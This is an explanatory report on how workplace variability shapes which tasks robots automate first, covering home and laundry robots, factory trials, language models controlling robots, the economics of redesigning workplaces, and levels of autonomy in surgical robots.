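Tests of Physical Intelligence's home robot measure the effect of new surroundings more directly. According to Rivière and Denain, its model π0.5, trained on data from around 104 homes, performed almost as well in unfamiliar homes as a comparison model trained in the test homes themselves. This suggests that about a hundred homes can be enough to prepare a robot for new ones, at least if its model has also learned from a lot of other data. But the robot often failed at its first attempt, so much of the remaining problem was a lack of skill, which training in more homes would not necessarily fix.

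A later model, π0.6, folded 50 items that were new to it in a home that was also new to it. But even the best systems have not been shown to cope with unfamiliar appliance controls. Rivière and Denain advise readers not to assume that a robot's skills transfer to new situations unless its developers have shown that they do.

Pretraining seems to be one reason for the progress. The Toyota Research Institute compared a pretrained model, fine-tuned for each task, with models trained only on that task. In 1,800 trials on real robots and 47,000 in simulation, the pretrained model matched or beat the single-task models on nearly all tasks. The comparison covers many tasks, but it doesn't show how far the pretrained model's advantage carries over to new places.

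More data doesn't always compensate for a less orderly start. Google DeepMind used 2,000 demonstrations to teach a robot an easy version of lacing shoes, and it succeeded 70% of the time. On a "messy" version, it succeeded 40% of the time after 3,000 demonstrations. The contact involved is presumably about the same in both versions, so if "messy" means a less orderly start, as it seems to, this is fairly clean evidence that variation lowers success rates.

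### Uniform napkins and mixed laundry

Laundry is one of the few kinds of work for which developers have reported success rates on both uniform and mixed items. In a 24-hour run without human help, DYNA Robotics' DYNA-1 model folded more than 850 napkins at about 60% of human speed, and 99.4% of the folds succeeded. Physical Intelligence's robot succeeds 95% of the time on T-shirts and shorts, but only 75% of the time on harder items such as jeans. Rivière and Denain collected these figures, and the failure rates below follow from them.

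| Robot and items | Success rate | Failures per 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| DYNA, napkins in a 24-hour run | 99.4% | 6 |
| DYNA, towels for commercial clients | 99% (accepted quality) | 10 |
| Physical Intelligence, T-shirts and shorts | 95% | 50 |
| Physical Intelligence, jeans and other hard items | 75% | 250 |

The failure rate on jeans is about 40 times the rate on napkins, but variety probably doesn't explain the whole gap. The two companies use different robots and may count successes differently. Jeans are also thicker and stiffer than napkins, and Physical Intelligence's robot takes at least ten times as long as a person to fold them, compared with about five times for simple items. A robot that folded identical jeans all day would probably still do worse than the napkin robot.

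DYNA's own results suggest that some kinds of variety slow folding only a little. Its improved model, DYNA-1i, folds shirts of different fabrics and sizes at about 40 an hour, compared with 35 an hour in the napkin run. DYNA has shown its robots folding in an office lobby, a car park and a conference hall. A new room probably changes little for a folding robot, because the cloth is still on a surface in front of it. How the cloth starts out seems to matter more. Physical Intelligence's robot takes about 20 times as long as a person to fold a T-shirt that starts inside out.

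For a home robot that does laundry, the relevant variation is mostly in the laundry itself. An employer can remove that variation by giving the robot only towels, but a household can't.

### Gemini Robotics 2.5 on a Mercedes-Benz line

In November 2026, Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2.5, a model that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements, and tested it in car factories and on more than 200 tasks in the lab. Depending on the type of lab task, success rates were 30% to 100% higher, in relative terms, than those of an earlier model. *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, reports that success at picking up pastries with tongs rose from 5% to 100%, closing a toolbox lid from 0% to 93%, untying a ribbon bow from 0% to 70%, and folding trousers from 0% to 40%.

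These are gains in skill. They show that the robot can now do more things, but they don't compare familiar rooms with unfamiliar ones.

The factory trial comes closer to testing new surroundings. According to Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026), Apptronik's Apollo 2 humanoid robots worked on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. Each robot moved loose metal brackets from a bin into the right containers for the cars on the line. One model kept track of the work while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands. The robots succeeded 96% of the time, and the project is still a proof of concept.

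Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, told reporters that a few weeks of additional training greatly improved the model and that its performance dropped only slightly on the real line, 智东西 reported. This is evidence of transfer from a practice setup to a real workplace, but it comes from only two plants and followed task-specific training. Both plants are also more predictable than a stranger's bedroom, because although the loose brackets lie at different angles every time, the bin, containers and parts are known in advance.

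The 96% is also hard to interpret. 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) notes that Google DeepMind didn't disclose the number of trials, the task time or the line speed. If 96% is the rate for a single bracket and a car needs 20 of them, 44% of the sets would be complete. If it is the rate for a complete set of 20, the robot places each bracket correctly about 99.8% of the time, which is close to what a factory might accept.

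The new model also has a mechanism that adjusts the robot's movements as it works to avoid hazards. It raised the robot's rate of finishing tasks safely by 33% near obstacles and 43% near people. Most tests of variation don't include people.

Google DeepMind also uses its language model Gemini 4 Argon to build simulated copies of real scenes and generate thousands of practice runs in them. If simulated variety works nearly as well as real variety, collecting a thousand environments would cost far less. 智东西 reports that adding these runs to real demonstrations helps robots adapt faster to new scenes and objects, but gives no figures.

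### General-purpose models as robot controllers

Until recently, nearly every robot that coped with variety ran on a model built for robots. In the autumn of 2026, general-purpose language models began to compete with these specialized models. *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes an early example, in which an OpenAI employee gave GPT-6 Astra a cheap robot arm and some brushes and asked it to paint the Golden Gate Bridge from a picture. By the fifth attempt, the painting was strikingly good. Developers normally train a model on hundreds of demonstrations for a particular arm, but nobody had done this for Astra.

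How a language model connects to a robot greatly affects which tasks it can complete. Anthropic's red team, which probes what its models can do, found that language models mostly fail when they have to control the joints directly. They can complete real navigation and handling tasks when they supervise an already trained controller or use simple tools to orient themselves.

Artificial Analysis's simulated humanoid test is the clearest test of performance in new surroundings, because the room and task details changed in each of a model's ten scored attempts per task. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 with 43.

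The results by task are some evidence against variability as an explanation. The test varied the scenes in much the same way for all ten tasks, but success varied widely. GPT-6.2 Astra never failed to play a melody on a toy piano, do a sum on an abacus or fit a part onto a cart that a conveyor brought. But in 90 attempts by all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack, and no model ended with a single piece of laundry in the washing machine. Something other than the changes in scene must explain the difference. The need for precise contact is a possible explanation, although fitting a part onto a cart requires it too. Cognitive difficulty is no better an explanation, because adding numbers requires more thought than loading laundry.

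The test had no comparison in unchanged scenes, so it can't measure how much the new rooms reduced performance. Simulated contact also never exactly matches real contact.

The Ember-0 test, from the robotics company XDOF, uses real two-armed robots. According to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), GPT-6 Astra completed 19.6% of attempts across its 16 tasks, and two months later GPT-6.2 Astra completed 41.2%. With 30 attempts at each task, a jump that large is very unlikely to be luck. The newer model tied a knot in a rope and spread out a T-shirt, which no earlier model had done in 143 valid attempts. But XDOF designed the protocol to filter out hardware differences and random disturbances, which makes the comparison fairer but removes much of the variation a working robot would face, so Ember-0 tests skill under controlled conditions.

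Playground's Robot Intelligence Index combines results from many benchmarks and rates each system by its odds of outscoring another on the same benchmark. In the three months to November 2026, the leading system's odds rose more than ninefold, compared with 2.4-fold in the previous 12 months. On precision tasks they rose 21-fold, after a year without measurable progress. GPT-6.2 Astra's odds of outscoring π0, the best system of October 2024, are about 100 to 1.

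Playground sells evaluations to companies that build such models, so it benefits when people follow benchmarks closely. Ninefold odds of beating a rival on its index don't mean a ninefold success rate, and the odds rise in the same way whether a robot has become more skilful in a familiar scene or better at coping with an unfamiliar one. The index is therefore good evidence that skill is rising quickly, but it provides little evidence of how much worse robots do in new surroundings.

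Language models are also slow between commands, which matters more where things move. *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay on MIT's website, attributes this partly to the time the models take to think and partly to internet delays. A delay of several seconds does no harm when the robot is sorting objects on a table, but it could be dangerous when a child runs into the room. The essay predicts that developers will overcome this problem.

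### Whether the penalty is shrinking

Robots now fail less often, but that doesn't show whether the penalty for variation is shrinking relative to other failures. Suppose better models raise the success rate of the robot described above from 99% to 99.9% on familiar cases and from 60% to 80% on new ones. Failures per 1,000 operations would fall from 14 to 3 in a job where 1% of cases are new, and from 88 to 41 in a job where 20% are new. Both jobs become easier to automate, but the varied one now has almost 14 times as many failures as the other, up from six times. This kind of progress would bring robots into varied workplaces sooner without changing which workplaces get them first.

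The order in which jobs are automated would change only if robots came to succeed as often on new cases as on familiar ones. The π0.5 result suggests that this can happen when a robot moves from one home to another. Cardenas's account of the Mercedes-Benz line also suggests it can happen, although he gave no figure for the drop in success. Both robots had training data for the kind of work they were doing. A fair test would report one robot's success rates on the same tasks in both familiar and unfamiliar places, as Physical Intelligence did with its comparison model.

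Practising on site may be cheaper than training on ever more homes. The models in the humanoid test prepared for each task with only five practice episodes. If a home robot could learn a customer's bedroom that way, the room would be familiar within a day. Toropov put the cost of an episode with GPT-6 Astra at about $5, so five practice runs would cost about $25 per task. Differences between homes would then matter much less than day-to-day changes within one home, which the robot can't practise on before they happen.

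## Changing the workplace to suit the robot

An employer can sometimes remove variation from a workplace instead of buying a robot that copes with it, so environmental variability is partly a choice. If manufacturers do this wherever wages are high or production volumes are large, robots will always be found in workplaces with little variation, even though wages and volumes determined which jobs were automated first.

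### Simon's two routes

Engineers can build a machine that responds flexibly to its environment, or they can simplify and stabilise the environment. Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, described this choice in a 1960 essay on whether machines would manage corporations. *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (Langlois, 2002) quotes the essay's central sentence: "We can adapt organism to environment or environment to organism."

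Langlois illustrates this with the crossing of the American continent. Early explorers relied on the flexibility of human legs to walk and climb. Once enough people had moved west, railway companies laid track, which removed almost all variation in the terrain for locomotives that would have been useless on open ground. The track was worth laying only because of the traffic, and Langlois argues that mechanising production likewise pays only if the runs are long enough.

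Redesign also makes any remaining variation more disruptive. Production lines are fast because their designers eliminated variation, so one wrong part can stop the whole line. Factories therefore surround their machines with inspectors, maintenance workers and schedulers, who deal with the irregularities. Because some of the variation has moved to these workers' jobs, a forecaster who looks only at the machine will overstate how much work it has taken over.

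Simon thought engineers were much further from replacing eyes, hands and legs than from matching the brain at solving problems. If so, changing the environment was the more promising route for physical work, at least for a while.

### Windshields on the line and on the road

In 2014 the economist David Autor used a similar argument to explain why so much manual work had not been automated. He started from Polanyi's paradox, the observation that people know more than they can tell. Programmers cannot write code for a task if nobody can state its rules. Engineers can get around this with machine learning, or by controlling the environment to remove the difficult parts of the task.

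Autor's example of control was the windshield. Robots install windshields in new cars on the assembly line, but technicians install the replacements.

On the assembly line, a robot picks up a car's glass with suction cups from a fixed location and moves it to a predetermined point, according to Assembly Magazine. Sensors on the robot then project laser lines across the edges of the glass and the opening to measure the small differences that remain. *Tomorrow's Technology Is Working* (Still, 1985) reported that General Motors was already using robots for this work in 1985 and was the only carmaker doing so. A technician who replaces windshields, by contrast, has to remove broken glass, prepare the old frame and fit the new windshield on whichever car comes next.

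Robots don't appear to replace windshields yet. Tesla's repair instructions, *Windshield (Remove and Replace)* (2026), still assign the work to technicians. The closest thing to a robot seems to be a motorised lifting system that Auto Windscreens (2019) introduced across its British network. It lets one technician handle large glass that used to need two, but the technician steers it with a handheld controller, so it doesn't count as automation in this report. In a 12-week trial, one technician completed 42 replacements with it, an average of 3.5 a week.

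The job has also become more complicated since the 1980s. Sprigler (2022), in slides for the American repair company Safelite, put the share of cars with a front camera at close to 90% for new cars and over 30% for all cars on the road. Technicians now have to deal with windshields both with and without cameras behind them.

The gap between the two jobs is therefore more than 40 years, although both involve precise contact with the same object. Fitting the glass takes about as much thought in a driveway as in a factory, so cognitive difficulty can't explain the gap. Variation can explain it, but the jobs also differ in other ways. The driveway job includes removing broken glass and cleaning up the frame, which are contact tasks the factory robot never faces, and the volume of work differs enormously.

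Low variability still predicts automation where a workplace had already become regular for other reasons. Henry Ford's engineers began building moving assembly lines in 1913 to speed up human workers, about 70 years before robots fitted windshields on such lines. A forecaster in 1960 could have scored the line as less variable than the driveway without knowing anything about robots, and would have got the order of automation right.

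In car repair shops, redesign came later. Collision Repair Mag dates the first North American shops designed around paint-drying robots to 2016. Painting robots followed, and CollisionWeek's *Quebec Fix Auto Locations Install Paint-Spraying Robots* (2026) reports that Fix Auto Dorval was the first collision repair shop in Canada to install one particular model. Trained technicians operate the robot, which sprays in programmed patterns. Both kinds of robot work on a car that stands still in a prepared space, and neither has to touch it. The repair trade has therefore automated the steps where redesign was cheap and contact unnecessary, which fits the variability claim and the contact explanation equally well.

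### Neighbouring tasks

Automating one task can also make the surroundings of neighbouring tasks more regular. Hanson (2019), in *Automation As Colonization Wave*, counts two tasks as neighbours if, for example, the same person tends to do both, objects or information pass from one to the other, or they happen close together in place and time. He compares automation to the settlement of a continent. Farmers cleared land near existing farms because they needed people to trade with, so settlement could keep spreading for a long time without much improvement in farming technology. He argues that automation spreads between neighbouring tasks in the same way.

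His evidence is an analysis of which American jobs became more automated over about 20 years. Largely the same features predicted automation throughout, but the jobs themselves shifted towards those features by about a third of a standard deviation. The strongest predictor was whether equipment sets the pace of the work. Working indoors in a controlled environment also predicted more automation, and varied tasks predicted less. This partly supports the variability claim, but jobs that require creative thinking or mathematics were also less automated, so the analysis supports cognitive difficulty as a predictor too.

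The evidence that automation spreads between neighbouring tasks is weaker. A job whose pace depends on equipment is already partly automated, so using that dependence to predict automation is nearly circular. Employers may also have standardised jobs for unrelated reasons, as Ford did. Averages across whole jobs can't show which task changed first.

If Hanson is even roughly right, job-by-job forecasts are systematically flawed because they treat each job's surroundings as fixed. They will predict automation too late for tasks next to machines. They will also miss that tasks in the same building should be automated within a few years of each other, even if their scores today are far apart. The same occupation could be automated at very different times in different places. A packer at the end of an automated filling line receives uniform boxes at a steady rate, while a packer for a small farm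 shop does not.

Langlois's point that irregularities move to people implies that the remaining tasks should get harder to automate, whereas Hanson expects them to get easier. Probably both happen, in different positions. A task supplied by a machine gets more uniform inputs, while a task that takes in goods from outside or deals with the machine's failures gets a higher proportion of irregular ones. When robots bring the shelves to warehouse workers, for instance, the picker stands in one place, which is easier for a machine, but spends the whole shift grasping different objects. So forecasters should consider how variable each task's inputs would be after the neighbouring tasks are automated, as well as how variable the task is now.

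### When redesign pays

Whether an employer will rebuild a workplace is mostly a matter of arithmetic. Automating a task pays when

*r* + *D*/*N* + *e* × *h* < *w*

with all costs measured per unit of work, such as one pick from a shelf or one household job:

- *r* is the robot's cost per unit, including purchase, power and maintenance.
- *D* is the one-off cost of redesigning the site.
- *N* is the number of units the site handles before the redesign wears out or becomes obsolete.
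- *e* is the exception rate, the share of units for which the robot needs a person's help.
- *h* is the cost of that help each time.
- *w* is what it costs to have a person do the unit.

Suppose a warehouse spends $2 million on redesign and handles 20 million picks. The redesign adds $0.10 to the cost of each pick. If a household spends $20,000 on wider doorways, standard drawers and labelled baskets, and its robot does 5,000 jobs, the changes add $4 to the cost of each job. That is 40 times the warehouse's cost per pick, although the household spends only a hundredth as much in total. These figures are invented, as are the others in the table, which assume a wage of $24 an hour, 100 picks an hour and ten minutes per household job.

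| Cost per unit | Warehouse pick | Household job |
|---|---|---|
| Person does it (*w*) | $0.24 | $4.00 |
| Robot (*r*) | $0.08 | $2.00 |
| Redesign (*D*/*N*) | $0.10 | $4.00 |
| Help after redesign (*e* × *h*) | 2% × $1 = $0.02 | 10% × $6 = $0.60 |
| **Total with redesign** | **$0.20** | **$6.60** |
| Help without redesign | 30% × $1 = $0.30 | 60% × $6 = $3.60 |
| **Total without redesign** | **$0.38** | **$5.60** |

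The warehouse should redesign and automate, because the robot costs less than a person only with the redesign. The household should do neither, because the alterations alone cost as much as the person and would pay off only after about 14,300 jobs, or 27 years at ten jobs a week.

If the same alterations served four kinds of chore, each done 5,000 times, they would add $1 to each job instead of $4, and the total would fall to $3.60, just below the cost of a person. This is Hanson's neighbour effect, in which the savings on the first chore have to justify the whole redesign, while later chores use it for free.

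With Simon's other route, the more flexible machine, a company pays for training once and spreads the cost over every job its robots do, whereas each household would have to pay for its own redesign. Suppose the company spends $50 million on training data so that its robot can cope with homes as they are, and the robots it sells do 100 million jobs. The training adds $0.50 per job. In the example, the unaltered home becomes worth automating when the robot needs help with fewer than a quarter of its jobs, because $2.00 + $0.50 + 25% × $6 = $4. I therefore expect redesign to be cheaper where work is concentrated in a few large sites, and flexible machines to be cheaper where it is scattered over many small ones. Flexible machines are useful in factories too. Robot vision systems from the French start-up Inbolt helped a Detroit plant become one of Stellantis's top performers, according to The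 Star's *How to make a robot better at its job?* (2026).

Painting robots in repair shops fall somewhere in between. FenderBender's *A (Robotic) Helping Hand* reports that scanning a car for the robot takes 45 minutes to an hour, and that each scan improves the system's database. If a scan costs $50, it adds $50 to the cost of one paint job when the shop never sees that model again, but only $0.50 per car when it serves 100 cars of the same model. Early adopters typically recover their investment in 1.5 to 2.5 years, though they are probably the shops with the most to gain from the robot.

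The rule is too simple in three ways, all of which make automation look better than it is. It leaves out interest on the money spent up front. It counts only failures that somebody notices, and an unnoticed mistake can cost far more than a call for help. It also compares the robot with a person in the old workplace, but a redesign may make people faster too, as Ford's did. Even with this bias, few tasks seem to pass at present, judging by Anthropic's estimate that robots are cost-competitive for 0.3% of job tasks.

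### The variation that remains

The variation that would remain after any redesign that pays for itself predicts which jobs are automated first better than today's variability does. Amazon's storage pods, the hip surgeon's clamp, a mine's private haul roads and an orchard replanted for machines all reduce variation. A stranger's bedroom keeps nearly all of its variation, because too few jobs take place there to pay for a redesign.

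A forecaster can estimate the redesign budget without using any information about robots, which avoids the mistake of inferring that redesign was affordable wherever robots already work. Nobody would spend more on a redesign than the cost of the human labour it could replace, so the budget can't exceed *w* × *N*. In the example above, that is $4.8 million for the warehouse and $20,000 for the household. Wage and production statistics can supply *w* and *N*, even for a year long before any robot arrived.

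Suppose fitting a windshield on the assembly line takes five minutes at $24 an hour, and the plant builds 250,000 cars a year. The labour costs $500,000 a year, all in one place. A mobile technician who replaces 1,000 windshields a year, at an hour each, costs $24,000, but the work is spread over 1,000 places. That leaves $24 to adapt each driveway for a robot, which is too little to change much.

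The forecaster then lists what varied in the task when people did it before automation, and estimates what it would cost to remove each source of variation. Engineers who don't know the deployment record could supply these estimates, based on the prices of things employers already buy for other purposes, such as fences, clamps, paving and standard containers. The forecaster removes the sources that cost least to remove until the budget runs out, then scores the remaining variation on the three-level scale. Fitting windshields would score level 1 in a factory and level 3 in a driveway.

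A forecaster would still face some difficult choices. Work can move to a site with a larger budget, as when a household sends its washing to an industrial laundry, and the forecaster has to decide in advance whether that counts as the same task. The company that wants to automate may also not own the surroundings. A robotaxi firm can't rebuild a city's streets, but it can map them in detail, which removes some of the variation the robot has to handle. Autor made this point about Google's early self-driving car, which he compared to a train on invisible tracks.

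The refined predictor also includes wages and volume, which could themselves explain which tasks are automated first. If it ranks tasks better than current variability does, the improvement might come entirely from the number of units per site. A fair test would therefore also rank tasks by labour cost per site alone. If that ranking did as well as the refined predictor, there would be little reason to measure variation.

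## Surgical robots

Machines have reshaped corneas and milled thigh bones for more than 30 years, but no machine routinely stitches a patient's bowel by itself. Environmental variability might explain the difference, because a clamped bone keeps its shape and position, while soft organs stretch, bleed and move with every breath. The length of surgeons' training can't explain it, because all surgeons train for many years.

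The table lists four procedures, roughly from the least varied to the most. It includes blood drawing, which isn't surgery, for comparison because it takes far less training. Each date is when a machine first made the decisive movements on a person.

| Procedure | What varies while the machine works | First autonomous use on people | Stage in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reshaping the cornea with a laser | Position of the eye | Late 1980s | Production |
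| Milling bone to a plan | Very little, once the bone is in a clamp | 1992 | Production |
| Drawing blood | Position of the vein as the needle pushes on it | About 2020 | Pilot |
| Gripping, cutting and suturing soft organs | Position, shape and appearance of the tissue | None | Lab, including living animals |

Environmental variability could predict that bone milling would be automated before eye surgery, since a clamped bone stays still and an eye moves during treatment. Laser eye surgery may have been automated slightly earlier because a beam of light can't push the tissue out of place.

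### Levels of surgical autonomy

Most "robotic surgery" is remote operation. *Humanoid robots make history, perform 2 surgeries in pigs for 1st time* (ABC News, 2026) describes two operations on pigs, and *Humanoid Robots Perform World-First Surgeries Without Doctors Present in Medical Breakthrough* (Curl, 2026) reports that surgeons controlled the humanoids' movements remotely.

Researchers describe how much a surgical machine does by itself on a scale that they adapted from self-driving cars. The wording varies between papers, but the levels are roughly these:

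| Level | What the machine does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | Follows, steadies or limits the surgeon's movements | da Vinci, the most common surgical robot |
| 2 | Carries out a task that the surgeon starts | AquaBeam, which removes prostate tissue with a water jet |
| 3 | Proposes a plan and carries it out once the surgeon approves | TSolution One, which mills bone |
| 4 | Makes medical decisions while a doctor supervises | None on the US market in 2023 |
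| 5 | Operates without a human | None on the US market in 2023 |

Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, screened 37,981 records from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and found 49 surgical robots that the agency had cleared in some form between 2015 and 2023. They placed 42 (86%) at Level 1, four at Level 2 and three at Level 3. The three Level 3 robots mill bone, plan prostate biopsies and harvest hair follicles, and none of them stitches tissue.

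That count is three years old, but *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery*, a review from January 2026, still cites the 86% figure. Surgeons still control operations in hospitals, according to Nordqvist's September 2026 article, *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room*.

Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal (2026), in *Surgery 4.0*, rate the same machines higher, putting laser eye surgery and bone milling at Level 4 because the machine, not the surgeon's hand, changes the tissue. But a surgeon approves the plan in both cases, which fits Level 3 better. The scale also measures how much a machine decides, not how much variation it can handle. A bone-milling robot can reach Level 3 because the surgical team has already removed most of the variation.

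### Eyes and bones

In laser eye surgery, the surgeon sets the parameters and docks the eye to the machine. A programmed laser then cuts a flap in the cornea while a suction ring holds the eye still, and a second programmed laser reshapes the tissue underneath. The eye can move during the reshaping, so a camera measures the pupil's position hundreds of times a second and mirrors redirect the beam. If the eye moves too far, the laser pauses. The procedure thus uses both of Herbert Simon's routes, changing the environment and adapting to it, within a few minutes.

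The tracker's job is manageable because the front of the eye moves almost as one piece, so a few numbers describe where all of it has gone. The same property makes bone milling possible. A team in Sacramento first used the milling robot ROBODOC on a patient in 1992. To use a plan based on a scan, the robot has to know how the scan lines up with the patient on the table. Engineers call this step registration, and in the original system it worked as follows:

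1. The surgeon fixed small metal pins in the patient's thigh bone before a CT scan, so that the scan showed both the bone and the pins.
2. On a computer, the surgeon chose an implant and its position in the bone.
3. In the operating theatre, the team clamped the bone to the robot, and the robot's probe touched each pin.
4. Software calculated the rotation and shift that would move the pins from their places in the scan to their places in the theatre.

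If *p* is a point in the scan and *q* is the same point in the operating theatre, then *q* = *Rp* + *t*, where *R* is the rotation and *t* is the shift. *R* and *t* have six unknowns in total, and three pins that aren't in a straight line are enough to find them. *R* and *t* then give the location of every other point in the bone, including points inside it that no camera can see.

Because bone is rigid, the distances between the pins must be the same in the scan and in the theatre, so a mismatch reveals a mistake before cutting starts. Registration must still be precise, because an error of half a degree in the rotation puts the cutter 1.3 mm off at a distance of 15 cm. If the bone slips in its clamp, the robot stops and the team registers it again. In later systems, which don't use pins, the surgeon touches dozens of points on the bone's surface, and software finds the position in which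 they best fit the scan.

These methods don't work for a bowel, which bends, fills, empties and slides between the scan and the operation. Each part moves differently, so no single rotation and shift can describe the change. Saeidi, Opfermann and colleagues (2022) write in *Autonomous Robotic Laparoscopic Surgery for Intestinal Anastomosis* that planning before the operation isn't viable in such variable surroundings. They note that CyberKnife, which they considered the most advanced autonomous system in use, treats brain and spine tumours with radiation. It works without contact, on targets enclosed in rigid bone.

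Two machines routinely remove soft tissue. AquaBeam follows a treatment map that the surgeon prepares with live ultrasound images, and the ARTAS robot harvests hair follicles while tracking the patient's movements. But AquaBeam doesn't have to grip anything, and ARTAS repeats one small action on the surface of the scalp. These machines suggest that work on soft tissue is much easier to automate when a robot doesn't have to hold or join the tissue, which is some evidence for the contact explanation.

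### Drawing blood

Robots milled bone before they drew blood, although cognitive difficulty and the harm from errors both predict that blood drawing would be automated long before bone milling. People learn to draw blood in weeks or months, and a miss usually means a second needle prick for the patient.

Variation probably explains part of this. Veins differ in depth and width between people, and they can roll away from the needle. In 2020, a team at Rutgers University published the first human trial of its device, which finds a vein with ultrasound and steers the needle into it. The device succeeded with 87% of 31 people. Among the 25 whose veins were easy to reach, the rate was 97%, so it must have failed with about half of the other six. The Dutch company Vitestro has since tested its machine in hospitals. Saeidi and colleagues also list Veebot, an earlier blood-drawing robot, as a proven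 system, but it doesn't seem to have reached routine use.

Wages may be another reason. A robot that replaces a few minutes of a technician's time saves a hospital little money, so it has to be cheap and fast before the hospital will buy it.

### Stitching the bowel in living pigs

After removing a piece of bowel, a surgeon has to join the two ends with a ring of stitches tight enough not to leak. Saeidi and colleagues automated most of this with their Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR). One robot arm held a suturing tool and the other a camera system, and both worked through small openings in the abdomen.

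The team suspended the bowel with temporary stitches and put fluorescent markers on it, which a near-infrared camera could follow even through blood. A neural network used the markers to detect the pause at the end of each breath. During the pause, the robot projected a pattern of stripes onto the tissue, calculated its three-dimensional shape and proposed plans for placing the stitches, from which a human operator chose one. After each stitch, the robot measured the tissue again, and if it had moved by more than 3 mm, the software recommended replanning. If a stitch missed, the operator adjusted the tool's position and repeated the stitch.

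The robot therefore needed a good estimate of the bowel's position only for the next stitch, not for ten minutes later. Bone is easy to work on because it is rigid. Repeated measurement compensates for the bowel's lack of rigidity, but it takes time and requires a person to approve the result.

The researchers tested STAR on artificial bowel and then on four living pigs. As a control, a surgeon operated on a fifth pig with ordinary keyhole instruments.

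| | STAR, artificial bowel | STAR, four living pigs | Surgeon, one living pig |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stitches placed | 118 | 86 | 21 |
| Right at the first attempt | 83% | 66% | 57% |
| Average time (minutes) | 55 | 62 | 26 |

All the pigs survived the planned week, and the tissue healed about equally well in both groups. Two of STAR's four joints held at 1.2 psi, the highest pressure tested, as the surgeon's did, but the other two leaked at 0.23 and 0.12 psi.

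STAR missed twice as often in living pigs as on artificial bowel. The researchers attribute the extra misses to differences in the animals' size, additional tissue movement, swelling, gas leaks and tool bending, most of which are forms of variation. The surgeon's misses showed no similar increase, but a single pig is too little evidence to compare people with the robot.

In 2016, an earlier version of STAR operated on living pigs with the bowel held outside the body and completed 58% of its stitches without adjustment. The 2022 version was a clear advance, but it still relied on a prepared workspace.

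### Clipping and cutting gallbladders

STAR's engineers wrote rules for each stage of the work. In *SRT-H*, published in Science Robotics in July 2025, Kim, Chen and colleagues instead trained a da Vinci robot on recordings. They used ordinary colour cameras and no markers.

*Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* describes a system that automates one part of gallbladder removal. The robot clips the duct and the artery that connect the gallbladder to the body, then cuts between the clips. Its training data came from 34 pig gallbladders and covered 17 steps. The paper reports about 17 hours of recordings, divided into roughly 16,000 short sequences, while the project's website gives about 18,000 demonstrations.

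SRT-H has two learned policies. Every three seconds, the high-level policy takes the latest images and produces an instruction in words, such as to grab the gallbladder. If it detects that something has gone wrong, it produces a correction instead, such as "move the left gripper closer to me". The low-level policy turns either one into about two seconds of movement. To teach recovery, the researchers deliberately put the robot in bad positions, such as a missed grasp, and recorded a person getting out of them.

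The team then tested the system on eight pig gallbladders it had not seen before, all outside the body. It completed all 17 steps on each without anyone steering it, although people swapped its tools and loaded new clips. ZME Science reports that it corrected itself about six times per operation. If it had been unable to correct one error in eight, more than half of the operations would have failed.

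Eight successes in eight attempts are impressive, but the true failure rate could still be as high as about 30%. SRT-H also took 41% longer than an expert surgeon. The gallbladders differed in shape, but there was no bleeding or breathing motion, so the test left out much of the variation that makes soft-tissue surgery hard. The robot did still work when the researchers poured red dye over the tissue to imitate blood.

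### From artificial tissue to living animals

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SurgVIL*, provide the clearest evidence of how a change of surroundings affects a surgical robot. They trained policies on artificial tissue for two short tasks, picking up a needle and cutting the duct or artery of a gallbladder, then tested the same robot on the same tasks with tissue from dead animals. They also tried adding videos of real operations to the training data, with software estimating the instruments' movements. Each rate in the table comes from 20 trials of the simplest of their three models.

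| Task and training data | Success on artificial tissue | Success on pig tissue |
|---|---|---|
| Needle, artificial tissue only | 85% | 5% |
| Needle, with surgical videos | 85% | 50% |
| Cutting, artificial tissue only | 80% | 15% |
| Cutting, with surgical videos | 85% | 70% |

Doubling the recordings on artificial tissue raised the needle score on that tissue to 95%, but the score on pig tissue fell to zero. This matches the earlier finding that more demonstrations in the same place add little. The robots often went to the wrong spot or misjudged the depth, so perception was much of the problem. Surgical videos helped a lot but did not fully solve it. With videos, the cutting score still fell from 70% to 50% when the duct and artery had switched places or the surgeon had not fully exposed them.

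The needle test comes close to isolating the effect of variation, because the task, robot and needle stayed the same. The cutting test isolates it less well, because real tissue also deforms differently under the scissors. Neither test included tissue that moved by itself.

*From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (Yee, Oh and colleagues, 2026) describes what seems to be the first learned policy to cut living tissue with an electrosurgical instrument. The researchers attached sensors to a surgeon's ordinary hand-held instruments and recorded 849 demonstrations of appendix removal on four live rabbits, then let the policy control two robot arms to operate on four others.

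In three rabbits, the policy completed the job, from approaching the appendix to cutting it with electric current, in 15 to 34 seconds without the surgeon touching the instruments. In the fourth, a safety limit on an arm's joints stopped the robot at the handover, and the surgeon finished by hand. All four rabbits survived the following week. The surgeon had put the instruments in place beforehand, so the robot performed only the central part of the operation.

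The surgeon also pressed a key to tell the policy which of four phases the operation had reached. The software meant to recognise the phase agreed with the surgeon only 24.6% of the time, about the same as random guessing. The researchers attribute this to a change of endoscope between training and testing, which altered the picture slightly. A surgeon would barely notice the difference.

Diagnosis, which involves no physical handling, has been automated much faster than surgery, as Moravec's paradox would suggest. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in Science of its AI system MAI-DxO, which questioned simulated patients and ordered tests. On very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, it was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials.

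### Regulation, liability and the cost of error

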